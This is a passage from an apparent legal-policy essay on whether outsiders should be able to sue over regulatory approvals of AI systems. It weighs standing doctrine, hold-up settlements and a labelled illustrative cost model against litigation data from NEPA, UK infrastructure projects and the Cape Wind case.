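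Smuha concedes that the analogy does not always hold and that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. She describes societal harm as usually building up from the repeated use of many systems by many organisations. A court that cancels one approval therefore removes only one contribution to the harm, and the regulator can fairly reply that this one made little difference. An obligation to assess combined effects would suit that sort of harm better than a lawsuit against a single deployment.

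### Procedure as a brake on government

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues against the assumption behind all these proposals that more procedure makes agencies more accountable. Every required step takes up the time of a few overworked managers, so other work is delayed. During the delay, opponents can lobby, an election can intervene, and the political opportunity may pass. About one in three challenges to US agency decisions succeeds on some ground. Agencies respond by avoiding decisions that might provoke a lawsuit, weakening those they do make, and spending effort on making the file defensible.

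Bagley also doubts that litigation prevents capture. The organisations best able to influence an agency are usually also the best able to sue it. By his count, of 106 reported federal cases in Washington from 2015 and 2016 about agency rules, regulated firms or their trade associations brought 66, and public interest groups took part in only 30. In a study he cites of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, industry submitted 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Courts are also bad at spotting capture, because a well-funded interest can help an agency write a convincing public justification. Part of the problem may lie in Congress or the White House, where a lawsuit against the agency cannot fix it.

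This is strong evidence that formally equal rights do not produce equal influence. It is weaker evidence against outside challenges to AI approvals, because Bagley mostly has in mind agencies trying to restrain business, where delay protects industry. When an agency grants a permit, delay holds up the company and helps its opponents. Under identical procedural rules, a lawsuit delaying a new AI safety standard would therefore help industry, while one delaying the approval of a particular robotaxi would help the robotaxi's opponents. Bagley names driverless cars and AI among the risks to which a slow state responds too late.

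His remarks on standing even support outside challenges. He complains that standing favours regulated firms over the people whom a rule protects, and he cites the tyre case. If only the developer can sue, an official who wants to stay out of court has a reason to approve the deployment. Taking away outsiders' right to sue would not reduce that pressure, because it comes from the developer's right to sue. Equal treatment could mean giving outsiders more access to the courts or giving both outsiders and developers less.

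Bagley accepts that procedures have benefits, says choosing among them is a matter of balance, and admits that good evidence on most of them is lacking. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, replied that he does not say where reformers should find the law that binds agencies now, and she points them to the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act contains little procedural detail, so following its text closely would cut back requirements that judges have added but still let outsiders sue.

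Liberals who want government to build more, including the writers Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, have taken up the argument of Bagley's article, according to an essay published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Bagley also disputes that procedure earns public trust, pointing out that 63 percent of Americans viewed the Federal Reserve favourably in 2018 although it is free of most of the usual procedural requirements. Popularity is an imperfect measure of whether people trust a particular decision. Experiments on participation test that more directly.

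### Weak lawsuits that pay

Economists call it hold-up when someone uses the power to block a project to extract payment. Suppose a lawsuit suspends a deployment that would be worth $10 million a month. Even if the challenger is certain to lose, a three-month case costs the developer $30 million and an 18-month case $180 million, plus legal fees. The developer is better off settling for any smaller amount. If bringing the case costs the challenger $1 million, a hopeless suit can be very profitable. A developer will pay at most the sum of the cost of delay, its legal costs and its expected loss from an adverse ruling, and only the expected loss depends on the merits of the case.

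According to Bagley, an agency facing a credible threat of litigation from industry may concede the industry's main demands, since a weak rule is better than no rule. An AI developer could face similar pressure when outside parties threaten to challenge its approval.

The argument holds only if the lawsuit stops or slows the project and the challenger's threat is believable. Without a stay, the developer faces only its legal costs and the risk of losing, although nervous investors or customers may still hold back. A challenger who wants only money, and would lose money by fighting to the end, may drop the case if the developer refuses to pay. But a competitor, or a campaigner who wants the product gone, gains from the delay itself and may never offer to settle.

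A developer also has little reason to settle unless doing so ends the dispute. A pipeline may have a few dozen neighbours, but an AI service used across the country has thousands of potential challengers, and paying one leaves the others free to sue. This makes simple extortion less attractive in AI cases. A short filing deadline makes it more attractive again, because once the deadline passes, the developer knows exactly whom it has to pay.

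Some settlements improve a project. San Francisco might have dropped its case in return for better data on blocked emergency vehicles, which would have benefited everyone on the city's streets. But if a group withdraws a sound complaint in return for a donation, the developer has captured that group, the third player in Ayres and Braithwaite's game. Requiring publication of settlement terms would help outsiders tell these two kinds of settlement apart. Project histories can partly show how often opponents of real projects sue mainly to cause delay.

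### Judges and the elected branches

American judges have a constitutional reason for keeping standing narrow. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court repeated that limits on standing keep litigants from using courts to take over powers that belong to Congress and the president. The president is responsible for carrying out the law, and if any citizen could sue over any approval, federal judges would become general supervisors of that work. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court refused to let Congress avoid this limit by giving every citizen the right to enforce a required procedure.

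*Abandoning Standing* (Murphy, 2008) proposes restraining judges in a different way, by dropping the requirement of a concrete, personal injury and having courts defer more to the agency once a case is before them. More people could then insist that a regulator explain its decision, but fewer would get it overturned. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies, but it has not made standing easier to establish.

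The constitutional argument does not apply to state courts or to an agency's internal appeals. Congress can open those internal appeals to anyone, as it did for high-risk medical devices. A future AI regulator could then hear a challenge from a digital-rights group that would lack standing in federal court. The process would still be unfair at the next stage, because a developer that lost the internal appeal could go to court and the group often could not.

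### Counting a small chance of a very large harm

Nash argues in *Standing's expected value* (2013) that courts deciding on standing have misunderstood what a risk is worth, and that any loss with a positive expected value should count as an injury. If the government destroys an investment worth $10, the owner has clearly suffered an injury. An investment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of paying $1 million has an expected value of $100, so destroying it is a larger loss. Nash applies the same reasoning to risks to life, where a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is equivalent to a $60 loss at the government's own valuation of a life.

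At the same value of about $6 million per life, the group that sued over tyre-pressure warnings was claiming a loss of roughly $72 to $500 per member. Under Nash's rule, the court would not have had to ask whether a risk that small can count at all, though the group's statistics would still have been unreliable.

Courts have moved in a different direction. *Standing Still* (Chin 2019) discusses *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held 5–4 that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing because the harm was not "certainly impending". A footnote left room for claims based on a "substantial risk". *Standing Uncertainty*, a 2015 student article, proposes using expected value to decide which risks are substantial, so that a greater harm could make up for a lower probability. That would be a smaller change than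 Nash proposes.

Nash's proposal would considerably change how courts treat catastrophic AI risk. If releasing a model added a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills 10 million Americans, the expected toll would be 10 deaths. On the figures above, that is a loss of $60 million, or about 18 cents for each of some 340 million people. A court applying existing doctrine would probably call the danger speculative, but under Nash's proposal everyone in the country would have suffered an injury.

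That universality is also the main obstacle. Nash acknowledges that courts may refuse complaints shared by everybody, but he regards this as a rule of judicial prudence, which Congress could override. A year after his article, the Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* that the bar on such generalised grievances comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot simply remove it. However, the Court had accepted in *FEC v. Akins* in 1998 that a concrete harm can count even if very many people share it, and gave mass injuries as an example. A lawyer for the 340 million would argue that death in an attack is as concrete as any harm, but it is uncertain how a court would respond.

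Evidence is the other problem. Critics doubt that judges can handle probabilities, and Nash replies that they already do so when they set bail or grant emergency injunctions. For standing, they would need to know only that the expected loss is above zero. The developer of a frontier model could dispute even that, arguing that the model also finds security flaws and speeds up vaccine research, so releasing it makes people safer overall. Leiter (2008) warned that probability thresholds for standing give a false appearance of objectivity, and a dispute between two sets of invented catastrophe estimates would support her warning. In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, Bradley and Young (2024) conclude that courts and scholars ask too much of standing doctrine when probability is involved, partly because they want one theory to answer several different questions.

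### An illustrative calculation

The value of outside challenges depends on how often approvals are wrong, how much harm the wrong ones do, and how long the lawsuits last. The following example uses invented figures to show how these factors interact.

Suppose 5 percent of approvals are defective and each defective one would cause $400 million of harm, for an expected harm of $20 million per approval. If challengers prove half the defects in court in time to prevent the harm, they save $10 million per approval. Suppose also that lawsuits suspend 30 percent of all deployments, sound or unsound, and that each month of suspension costs $10 million. Delay then costs an average of $9 million per approval if a case takes three months, and $54 million if it takes 18.

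If courts grant no stays, the delay cost almost disappears, but a defective system keeps doing harm until the ruling. If that harm is spread evenly over 24 months, a three-month case can prevent seven-eighths of it, and an 18-month case only a quarter.

| Average per approval | 3-month case | 18-month case |
|---|---|---|
| **With a stay:** harm prevented | $10m | $10m |
| Cost of delay | $9m | $54m |
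| Net result | +$1m | −$44m |
| **Without a stay:** harm prevented | $8.75m | $2.5m |
| Cost of delay | close to zero | close to zero |
| Net result | about +$8.75m | about +$2.5m |

With automatic stays, challenges do more good than harm only if cases finish within about three and a third months. A deadline for the court's decision matters a lot with stays, because each extra month costs $3 million per approval. Without stays, the deadline still helps, because each month saved prevents about $0.4 million of harm. A filing deadline matters too, because the harm starts when the approval is granted, not when the lawsuit is filed.

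The same figures can be used to estimate when a judge should grant a stay. Suspending a deployment for a month costs $10 million and, if the system is defective, prevents about $17 million of harm, so a stay is worthwhile only if the challenge has at least about a 60 percent chance of being right. In the example only one suit in twelve succeeds, so stays should be rare. But if all $400 million of harm occurred in the first three months, a stay would prevent $133 million a month, and a 7.5 percent chance would be enough. A sensible rule would consider both the strength of the case and how fast the harm arrives.

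The calculation leaves out deterrence, which may be the largest benefit. Developers who expect scrutiny may fix faults before they apply. If the share of defective approvals fell from 5 to 4 percent, the harm avoided would rise from $10 million to $12 million per approval. Of that, $4 million would come from defects that never occurred and $8 million from those that challengers still caught. But if developers and regulators together spent another $2 million per application on defensive paperwork to guard against litigation, that would cancel the improvement. The example also ignores legal fees, settlements of weak suits, and rulings that wrongly stop a sound system.

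Its most serious omission is irreversible harm. The result without a stay assumes that a successful challenge stops the remaining harm. This is plausible for hiring software or a robotaxi fleet, which the operator can switch off. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, copies will remain in circulation whatever the court decides. A challenge to that kind of approval can prevent little harm unless it suspends the release.

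## What court records show about challenges to environmental permits

The calculation above uses invented figures for how often people sue, how often they win and how long their cases take. Nobody can measure these yet for AI approvals. For environmental permits, several researchers have counted the lawsuits under NEPA, the US environmental review law. Most of them take a side in the US debate over whether to make permits easier to get, and they draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers.

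### How often people sue

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) adds up thirteen annual surveys in which the White House's Council on Environmental Quality asked federal agencies about their NEPA cases. From 2001 to 2013, the agencies reported 1,499 new lawsuits, about 115 a year. The number of decisions is much less certain because the government keeps a full list only of environmental impact statements, the longest kind of study. Ruple and Race estimated about 51,000 decisions a year by scaling up from that list, using an official estimate that impact statements make up about 1 percent of reviews. That gives one lawsuit for every 450 decisions. They also quote a rival estimate of about 145,000 reviews a year, which would make it one in roughly 1,250.

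Ruple and Race concluded that litigation is not a great burden, and they advised against strict deadlines and page limits for impact statements. The Wilburforce Foundation, a conservation funder, paid for the work but had no say in its methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants to loosen permitting rules, accepted Ruple and Race's data but rejected their conclusion in *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (2025). It pointed out that most of the reviews are categorical exclusions, which are quick sign-offs for routine actions such as hiring staff. Almost nobody sues over those, so including them makes the litigation rate look very low.

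In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Bennon and Wilson (2023) took 355 energy and transport projects that had completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018 and searched legal databases for suits against each one, looking for settlements and lawyers' briefs as well as judgments. Of these projects, 100 (28 percent) faced suits before construction, and 89 of those faced at least one suit alleging a breach of NEPA. Litigation rates varied widely by type of project.

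| Type of project | Projects | Share sued | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | 56% | 2.1 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Power transmission | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

The samples are small. The solar figure is 14 of 22 projects, and solar was the only sector whose rate stood out statistically after Bennon and Wilson controlled for other features. They also give the pipeline rate as 50 percent elsewhere in the article.

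Projects with short reviews attracted more suits, and Bennon and Wilson suggest that funding sources explain much of this. Private investors in a solar farm have capital at risk during the review, so they would rather finish it quickly and face a lawsuit. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study until opponents have less to attack. If that is right, AI developers will probably make the same choice as solar investors, because their products lose value with each month of waiting.

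Ruple and Race saw a similar pattern among eight federal agencies and took it as a warning that faster reviews lead to more lawsuits. Their correlation was not statistically significant, and the cause may be the type of project each agency handles. For example, the Forest Service completes reviews quickly and faced 35 percent of the suits in their data, but logging is contentious however long the review takes.

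A lawsuit rate of one in 450 for all reviews is compatible with a rate of 28 percent for impact statements. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 reviews need an impact statement, about the same share as in Ruple and Race's data. If opponents sue over 28 percent of the 500, they bring 140 suits. One suit per 450 reviews makes 222 suits in all, so the other 82 are over the 99,500 smaller reviews, or about one in 1,200. A project with an impact statement is then over 300 times as likely to be challenged in court as one without.

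The real gap is probably smaller, because large energy and transport projects are unusually controversial. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, a 2025 study of more than 1,400 cases, found that impact statements were at issue in 37 percent of trial court rulings. In the example, that would be about 80 suits, or 16 percent of the 500. Ruple and Race likewise found that 16 percent of final impact statements led to a court ruling on whether they were adequate, although their figure excludes settled and withdrawn challenges.

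For AI, the share of approvals challenged in court would depend on what the regulator has to approve. If every software update to a robotaxi needed its own approval, most would be challenged as rarely as categorical exclusions are. Licences for frontier models or citywide robotaxi services would be more like pipeline approvals, and a substantial share would probably end up in court.

### Who sues

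Public interest groups were the most common plaintiffs in the 2001 edition of the Council on Environmental Quality's *NEPA Litigation Surveys*, with 175 of 459 entries. Individuals and citizens' associations accounted for 95, businesses 52, local governments 37 and tribes 11. Most of the rest were combinations, such as a town suing with its residents.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. The institute campaigns for permitting reform and worked with lawyers from Holland & Knight. It found that non-profit groups brought 72 percent of the cases, and that ten organisations brought 35 percent of those, or about a quarter of the total. In disputes over forest management, ten groups brought 67 percent. The 2025 study also covers the trial courts and shows much the same pattern, with non-profits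 involved in 75 percent of judgments and a single group in 28 percent of the rulings on energy projects.

The Breakthrough Institute presents this concentration as evidence that a few determined opponents hold up projects that everyone else needs. It cites one Montana organisation that brought 24 suits over forest management in California, about 37 percent of the state's total. But the same concentration would arise if suing a federal agency takes specialist lawyers and years of experience, which few groups have. Under either explanation, concentration weakens the case for relying on outsiders to guard against regulatory capture, because a firm can win over a few groups more easily than many. Fewer organisations have experience litigating over AI than over the environment, so challenges to AI approvals may be even more concentrated at first.

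Court records also give some idea of how often standing stops a case. Ruple and Race found that about a fifth of NEPA cases ended on jurisdictional grounds, a category that includes standing as well as cases brought too early or too late. Between 2005 and 2013, agencies won 86 percent of these. That figure doesn't show that objections to standing usually succeed, because when one fails, the judge goes on to review the environmental study and the case is counted in a different category. They cite research on cases from 2001 to 2015 which found that standing was the most contested issue and that agencies seldom won on it.

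A group worried about a general-purpose model would have more trouble finding an injured member than a group protecting a forest does, so AI suits would probably fail for lack of standing more often than the environmental record suggests.

### Who wins

Federal agencies win most NEPA cases in every study, though each study defines winning differently.

| Study | Cases | Result for the agencies |
|---|---|---|
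| Ruple and Race | 1,850 outcomes in federal courts, 2001–2013 | Won 63%, lost 19%, neutral 18% |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2025 | Over 1,400 trial and appeal cases | Lost 26% of rulings |

Ruple and Race count a dismissal without a settlement as a win for the agency, even if the plaintiff dropped the case. They count a case as a loss if the agency withdrew the project before judgment, and they treat settlements as neutral. Without the dismissals and neutral outcomes, agencies won about 71 percent of the remaining cases, close to the 2025 Breakthrough figure. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two sides therefore comes from definitions.

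The most recent figures come from NAEP, the US association of environmental professionals, which counted 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, won six in part and lost three. They may do better in future, because Bloomberg Government reports that appeals courts have mostly deferred to agencies since the Supreme Court's ruling of May 2025.

An 80 percent win rate for agencies does not show how many of the suits were bad, because very different situations can produce the same rate. Suppose 100 groups sue. If 20 of the approvals have a legal flaw and judges catch every one, plaintiffs win 20 percent of the time. They also win 20 percent if 40 approvals have a flaw but judges defer so heavily to agencies that they catch only half of them. If 40 approvals have a flaw and judges would catch them all, but the agencies settle 25 of those cases before judgment, plaintiffs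 win 15 of the remaining 75, which is again 20 percent.

In Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, objects to the Breakthrough Institute's first study. Drawing on work by his colleague Jonah Gelbach, he argues that win rates are weak evidence of how strong the claims are or which side the law favours, because both sides choose which cases to bring and which to settle. He also notes that a win rate means little without a comparison, since the government does well in most lawsuits against it.

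Ruple and Race cite studies in which federal agencies won about 70 percent of challenges to their decisions in general, and between 64 and 81 percent on appeal. By those figures, people who sue under NEPA succeed about as often as others who sue federal agencies. In environmental and land cases as a whole, the government lost 11 percent of the outcomes that officials had classified, compared with 19 percent in NEPA cases, but the two sets of records classify outcomes too differently for a firm conclusion.

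Both sides of the debate have nevertheless inferred motives from win rates. In a 2025 study, the Breakthrough Institute treats the low success rate as a sign that NEPA has become "a tool for obstruction". Ruple and Race point out that environmental groups won 35 percent of their cases in the trial courts while other plaintiffs won 16 percent, and infer that the groups choose their cases carefully and don't file frivolous ones. Both inferences are weak because factors other than motive affect win rates. Environmental groups may have better lawyers, for example, or agencies may settle more often with other plaintiffs.

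Politics also affects how often plaintiffs win. According to research that Bennon and Wilson summarise, NEPA plaintiffs were twice as likely to win in the trial courts under George W. Bush as under Barack Obama. The difference is more likely to come from improvements in the agencies' studies, or from judges viewing the two administrations differently, than from a decline in the quality of the plaintiffs' arguments.

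A win under NEPA means only that the agency's study was inadequate, and the project may still have been a good one. Similarly, a court could send back an AI approval because the regulator had ignored some evidence, and the system might still be safe. A high success rate for challengers would show that the regulator often did its job badly, but not how many dangerous systems it had approved.

### How long cases last

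Published estimates of how long these challenges take range from about a year and a half to more than four years, mainly because researchers use different start and end points. In the Breakthrough Institute's 2025 study, the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent of projects spent more than six years. The median time from final approval to final ruling, which includes the time before anyone sued, was 2.5 years for all projects and three years for energy projects. Plaintiffs typically sued within six months of the approval, although the general deadline is six years.

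The 2024 study gives a longer average, 4.2 years, because it counts from when the agency publishes its environmental study until the appeal ends. Legal Planet criticised it for overstating delay because it leaves out every case that finished in a trial court. Cases that agencies win are not much quicker. They take a median of nearly two years from approval to final ruling, according to *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants courts to cancel fewer approvals.

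None of these figures measures how long a project actually stood still, because most developers may carry on building during the case. Ruple and Race found that plaintiffs obtained a temporary halt in 128 of the 1,499 suits, or about one in twelve. (The surveys did not record how many plaintiffs asked for one.)

That greatly changes the illustrative calculation, which assumed that lawsuits would suspend 30 percent of deployments. If opponents sue over 28 percent of approvals and get a temporary halt in one case out of twelve, only about 2.4 percent of deployments stop. The average cost of an 18-month delay then falls from $54 million per approval to a little over $4 million. The lower figure is probably an underestimate, because lenders may refuse to finance a project during a lawsuit, which stops work without a court order, and judges also halt some projects at the end of a case. The Breakthrough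 Institute found that courts stopped work in nearly one in four rulings on projects to clear flammable vegetation from forests.

AI developers depend less on this kind of project finance after approval because they have already spent much of a model's cost by the time they apply, while a solar farm needs most of its money after it gets its permit. An AI developer could therefore launch a model during a lawsuit more easily than a pipeline company could start digging.

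Long cases are a bigger problem for people challenging AI approvals than for people challenging environmental permits. A highway will still be there after a 19-month case, but a developer may have replaced its model by then, and the court may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide. Robotaxi services last longer than individual models, and San Francisco's challenge to the Waymo approval reached a ruling about two years after the approval.

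### What the records leave out

The most obvious omission from the data is lawsuits that end without a recorded decision. The 2025 Breakthrough study relies on court decisions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database that does not include every case. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), also by Biber, credits the study with useful data on duration and claims, but notes that cases without a recorded decision may be shorter and may involve different plaintiffs. Bennon and Wilson searched for settlements too, but they write that legal databases focus on published cases, which makes settled cases much harder to study. Some settlements may have changed the project more than a court victory would have.

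Other disputes never become lawsuits because the threat of one is enough to change what agencies do. Agencies add material to their studies to leave challengers fewer gaps to point to, a practice known as "litigation-proofing". Official guidance has recommended a limit of 150 pages for most impact statements since 1978, but between 2013 and 2018 the average was 661 pages plus 1,042 pages of appendices. In a 2010 survey cited by Bennon and Wilson, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed a full statement. Bennon and Wilson also found that projects with a supplementary statement were more likely to face a lawsuit. They think agencies write these statements when they already expect a lawsuit, and doubt that the extra study provokes it.

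The threat of litigation may also stop people from proposing projects at all. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* calls these lost projects an "invisible graveyard" and argues that investors who cannot rule out a very long review and lawsuit will back fewer projects, even if most would get through without trouble. Court records cannot show how many projects were never proposed for this reason.

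Federal agencies completed 1,776 environmental impact statements in 1976 and 577 in 1984. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of this fall to agencies and developers avoiding projects that would need an impact statement. Ruple and Race suggest a more favourable explanation for a smaller decline between 2001 and 2013, which is that agencies had become better at reducing environmental damage to a level that needs only a shorter study. Either explanation could fit both periods.

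The evidence on cancelled projects is also ambiguous. By autumn 2022, 14 percent of the projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample had been abandoned, and projects that opponents had sued over were more likely to have been abandoned, even after accounting for project type. The lawsuits may have ended some of these projects, but projects with weak finances or little political support are also easier targets and might have failed anyway.

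Finally, court records leave out decisions that improved because somebody could have sued. If an agency moves a road away from a wetland to avoid a lawsuit, it produces the result the law's supporters want, but no case appears in any database. Biber notes that the threat of lawsuits may have made other projects worse, and court records cannot show which effect is larger.

These gaps would be wider for AI, because a developer that drops a feature for fear of a challenge does not have to tell anyone. A highway agency announces its plans and takes comments on a draft, so researchers can at least see which projects it abandoned or altered.

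Biber proposes choosing an important type of project, listing every proposed project of that type, and following each through review, approval and any lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson also propose that agencies publish the documents from lawsuits over their projects. For NEPA, researchers would have to reconstruct much of this information from scattered files. An AI regulator could, at little cost, record every application, objection, settlement and change from its first approval onward.

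## What project histories show about delay and deliberate obstruction

Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, has used roughly the method Biber proposes to study renewable energy. Its researchers listed 92 large solar, onshore wind and geothermal projects, almost all of those that completed an individual NEPA review between 2009 and 2023, and followed each one from application to operation. Biber welcomed the method in Legal Planet's *Two more recent NEPA studies* (2025), but the data cover only developers who needed federal land, money or permits. Those developers built about 10 percent of the solar capacity and 3.7 percent of the wind capacity added nationally in those years.

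### From application to operation

The table covers the 48 solar and wind projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. It combines dates from Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* with the lawsuits that *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) traced for the same projects. Some rows count fewer projects because dates are missing or the developer gave up.

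| | Solar (32 projects) | Wind (16 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Application to start of formal review | Over two years for 12 of 21 | Under two years for all 13 |
| Average formal review | 27 months | 45 months |
| Approval to operation | Four years or more for 9 of 24 | Four years or more for 7 of 14 |
| Projects sued over | 12 | 8 |

None of the 16 solar farms with complete dates was fully running within five years of its first application, so the average review, at 27 months, took up less than half of the wait. Reviews for all US impact statements averaged 54 months. Eleven of the solar reviews ran long. In four, the design or the owner changed as photovoltaic panels displaced an older technology. In another four, environmental or tribal objections led to a smaller project, and in three the agency was slow.

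Opponents almost always sued after the approval. Trial courts usually ruled within about a year, and appeals took at least two more years, so Biber considers the appeals courts a key place to save time.

Yet projects that faced lawsuits took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, almost the same as the 40.9 months for other projects. This is weaker evidence than it looks that lawsuits cause no delay, because the averages combine opposite results for wind and solar. Wind farms that faced lawsuits took about 16 months longer than other wind farms, while solar farms that faced them took about 15 months less than other solar farms. Many of those solar farms were on a government fast track and had to start building by September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees, which may explain their speed.

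The comparison also leaves out projects that never opened. Developers abandoned four of the 12 solar farms with a lawsuit and three of the 20 without one. Fraas and colleagues judge that lawsuits ended or helped end three projects across all types and significantly delayed six more. They consider the sample too small for meaningful statistical analysis.

The existing dates show how long each stage lasted but not why, so nobody can say how many months of delay came from financing or from waiting for a grid connection. The researchers suspect that both held projects up after approval. In Resources, the institute's magazine, they urge agencies and developers to record the causes of delay as they occur.

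The comparison applies poorly to AI. A solar farm typically needs more than three years after approval to get built, so a one-year trial can run during that time without delaying its opening. An approved AI service may launch within days, so if a court suspends it, nearly all of the suspension is time it would otherwise have been operating.

The timing of the lawsuits may be a better guide. Nearly all the challenges to the Bureau of Land Management, which approved most of the solar farms, concerned its first batch of fast-track projects. Opponents complained of hurried studies and poor consultation with tribes. Fraas and colleagues report no new suits against the bureau's reviews after January 2014, although they list a tribal challenge to a redesigned solar farm that December. They suggest that opponents saw how rarely they won and turned to negotiation, and that developers learned to consult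 earlier and avoid sensitive sites. A new AI licensing scheme could attract most of its lawsuits in its first years, especially if the regulator hurries.

### Major infrastructure in Britain

Under the Planning Act 2008, a UK minister approves the largest roads, power stations and similar projects. In 2024 the government asked Lord Banner, a planning barrister, whether "inappropriate" lawsuits were delaying them. His *Independent review into legal challenges against Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2024) found 34 challenges since the Act came into effect, 30 of them against approvals. Four of the 30 had succeeded, two because the government conceded. One person he consulted put the number of decisions at 135, which would mean that opponents challenged about 22 percent of them.

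Cases that went to a full hearing in the High Court took an average of 39 weeks to reach judgment. Appeals took an average of 40 weeks in the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court took about 16 weeks to decide whether to hear a case. A challenger who lost at every stage could therefore keep a case alive for about 95 weeks, or nearly two years, plus the time allowed for filing each appeal. These averages come from small and different groups of cases, and individual cases varied widely.

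A short lawsuit can cause a long, costly delay, because wildlife surveys may have to take place in a particular season and contractors booked months ahead may not be free later. National Highways, the government company that runs England's main roads, estimated that legal challenges added between £66 million and £121 million to the cost of each affected scheme. This is the promoter's own estimate, and for roads, taxpayers bear the cost.

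Banner concluded that the courts should deal with unsuccessful claims faster, for example by giving claimants two chances instead of three to get permission for a full hearing. He saw no convincing case for narrowing standing.

### Court orders, caution and paperwork

A lawsuit can delay a project because a judge stops the work, investors or officials wait for the outcome, or an agency spends longer on its study beforehand. Only the delay from court orders is easy to measure, since the dates are in the court file. Fraas and colleagues found a single temporary restraining order, which the Quechan Tribe obtained against the Imperial Valley solar project in California. But even a short order can have large effects. The tribe announced in February 2011 that it would seek a permanent halt, and within weeks the developer had sold the project to a buyer that moved it to nearby farmland.

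Voluntary waiting is much harder to measure. Four of the 12 solar farms with a lawsuit were generating power before the appeal judges ruled, so some developers did not wait. But many British promoters will not compulsorily buy land while a case could still change the terms of the approval, which leaves landowners not knowing when or whether they will have to sell. Researchers can compare projects that faced lawsuits with similar ones that did not, but they would need records from lenders and developers to know why work had not started.

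Researchers can count the pages in impact studies and add up contractors' bills, but they cannot easily tell which pages were written because of the threat of a lawsuit. The US Department of Energy spent $220 million on contractors for 38 impact statements between 2003 and 2012, or about $5.8 million each. The Institute for Progress cites a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency who speculated that up to 90 percent of the detail in such studies is meant to ward off lawsuits. In Britain, one person told Banner that showing an effect was too minor to need a full assessment took almost as much work as the full assessment.

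Government records of 1,269 impact statements, completed mostly between 2010 and 2018, offer more systematic but only suggestive evidence. Reviews took longer in California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York and Washington, five states whose own environmental laws give outsiders more opportunity to intervene, including by making it easier for uninjured people to sue. Final statements there averaged 2,273 pages with appendices, compared with 1,693 overall. Most of the extra time came between the final statement and the decision, when an agency would be checking its legal defences. However, opponents in these states may simply be better organised, and some projects there also needed a state review.

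An AI regulator would probably see the same defensive habits, but page counts would be a less useful measure of them. Officials and developers can now use AI to produce a long safety report with little effort, so a report's length is weak evidence of the time spent on it. Staff hours per application would be a better measure.

### Cape Wind

In November 2001, Cape Wind Associates applied to build 130 wind turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts. The company expected them to supply up to three quarters of the electricity needed on Cape Cod and the nearby islands. According to a chronology from BOEM, the federal bureau that regulates offshore energy, the government approved the lease in April 2010 and the construction plan a year later. Reviews by two successive agencies took up most of that time.

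National Geographic lists the opponents as the town of Barnstable, the Wampanoag Tribe of Gay Head, a public employees' organisation and the Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound. William Koch, a billionaire whose home overlooked the site, was a leading backer of the Alliance. In 2013 he told the Massachusetts outlet now called CommonWealth Beacon that one of his strategies was to "delay, delay, delay" and the other was to elect politicians who shared his low opinion of alternative energy. Several established environmental groups supported the wind farm, and Greentech Media reported that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Massachusetts Audubon Society filed briefs in its favour.

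The Institute for Progress says the developer won 31 of 32 lawsuits. That count may be slightly high, because opponents won at least two rulings in the D.C. Circuit. One, in 2011, reversed the federal aviation regulator's finding that the turbines posed no hazard to aircraft, according to Kaplan Kirsch & Rockwell, the town's lawyers. The other came in 2016, after the project had lost its customers.

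Those customers were two utilities that had agreed to buy 77.5 percent of the power. They could withdraw if Cape Wind had not arranged its financing and started construction by the end of 2014. Power Magazine's *Cape Wind Finally Blows Out* (2015) reports that the company could have extended the deadline by six months with a deposit of $645,000, a tiny sum for a project costing about $2.5 billion. Instead of paying, it argued that the lawsuits were beyond its control and excused the missed deadline. Both utilities cancelled within a week.

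Power Magazine blames the price. The contracts started at 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what the utilities were paying for onshore wind power, and the head of one utility's parent company said he had been waiting for the first chance to get out of the deal. Saving Seafood, a fishing industry site, reposted a local news report that blamed time and financial constraints more than pressure from opponents. But those constraints and that pressure overlap, since lawsuits take time and can make lenders nervous.

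According to the official chronology, BOEM did not clear the final design until September 2014, less than four months before the contract deadline, so the company would have struggled to meet it even with no case pending. Without the lawsuits, though, lenders might have been ready to provide the money sooner, and the company might then have finished the design earlier. A comparable wind farm without lawsuits would help settle the question, but Cape Wind was the first of its kind in the country.

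In July 2016 the D.C. Circuit found that the government had approved the lease without adequate seabed surveys. Randolph (2016), in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Hopper*, quoted internal emails in which the bureau's geologist warned that the data were insufficient for even one turbine location. The court cancelled the impact statement and barred construction until the bureau supplemented it, but left the lease and the other approvals in force, partly because repeating the whole process would be costly.

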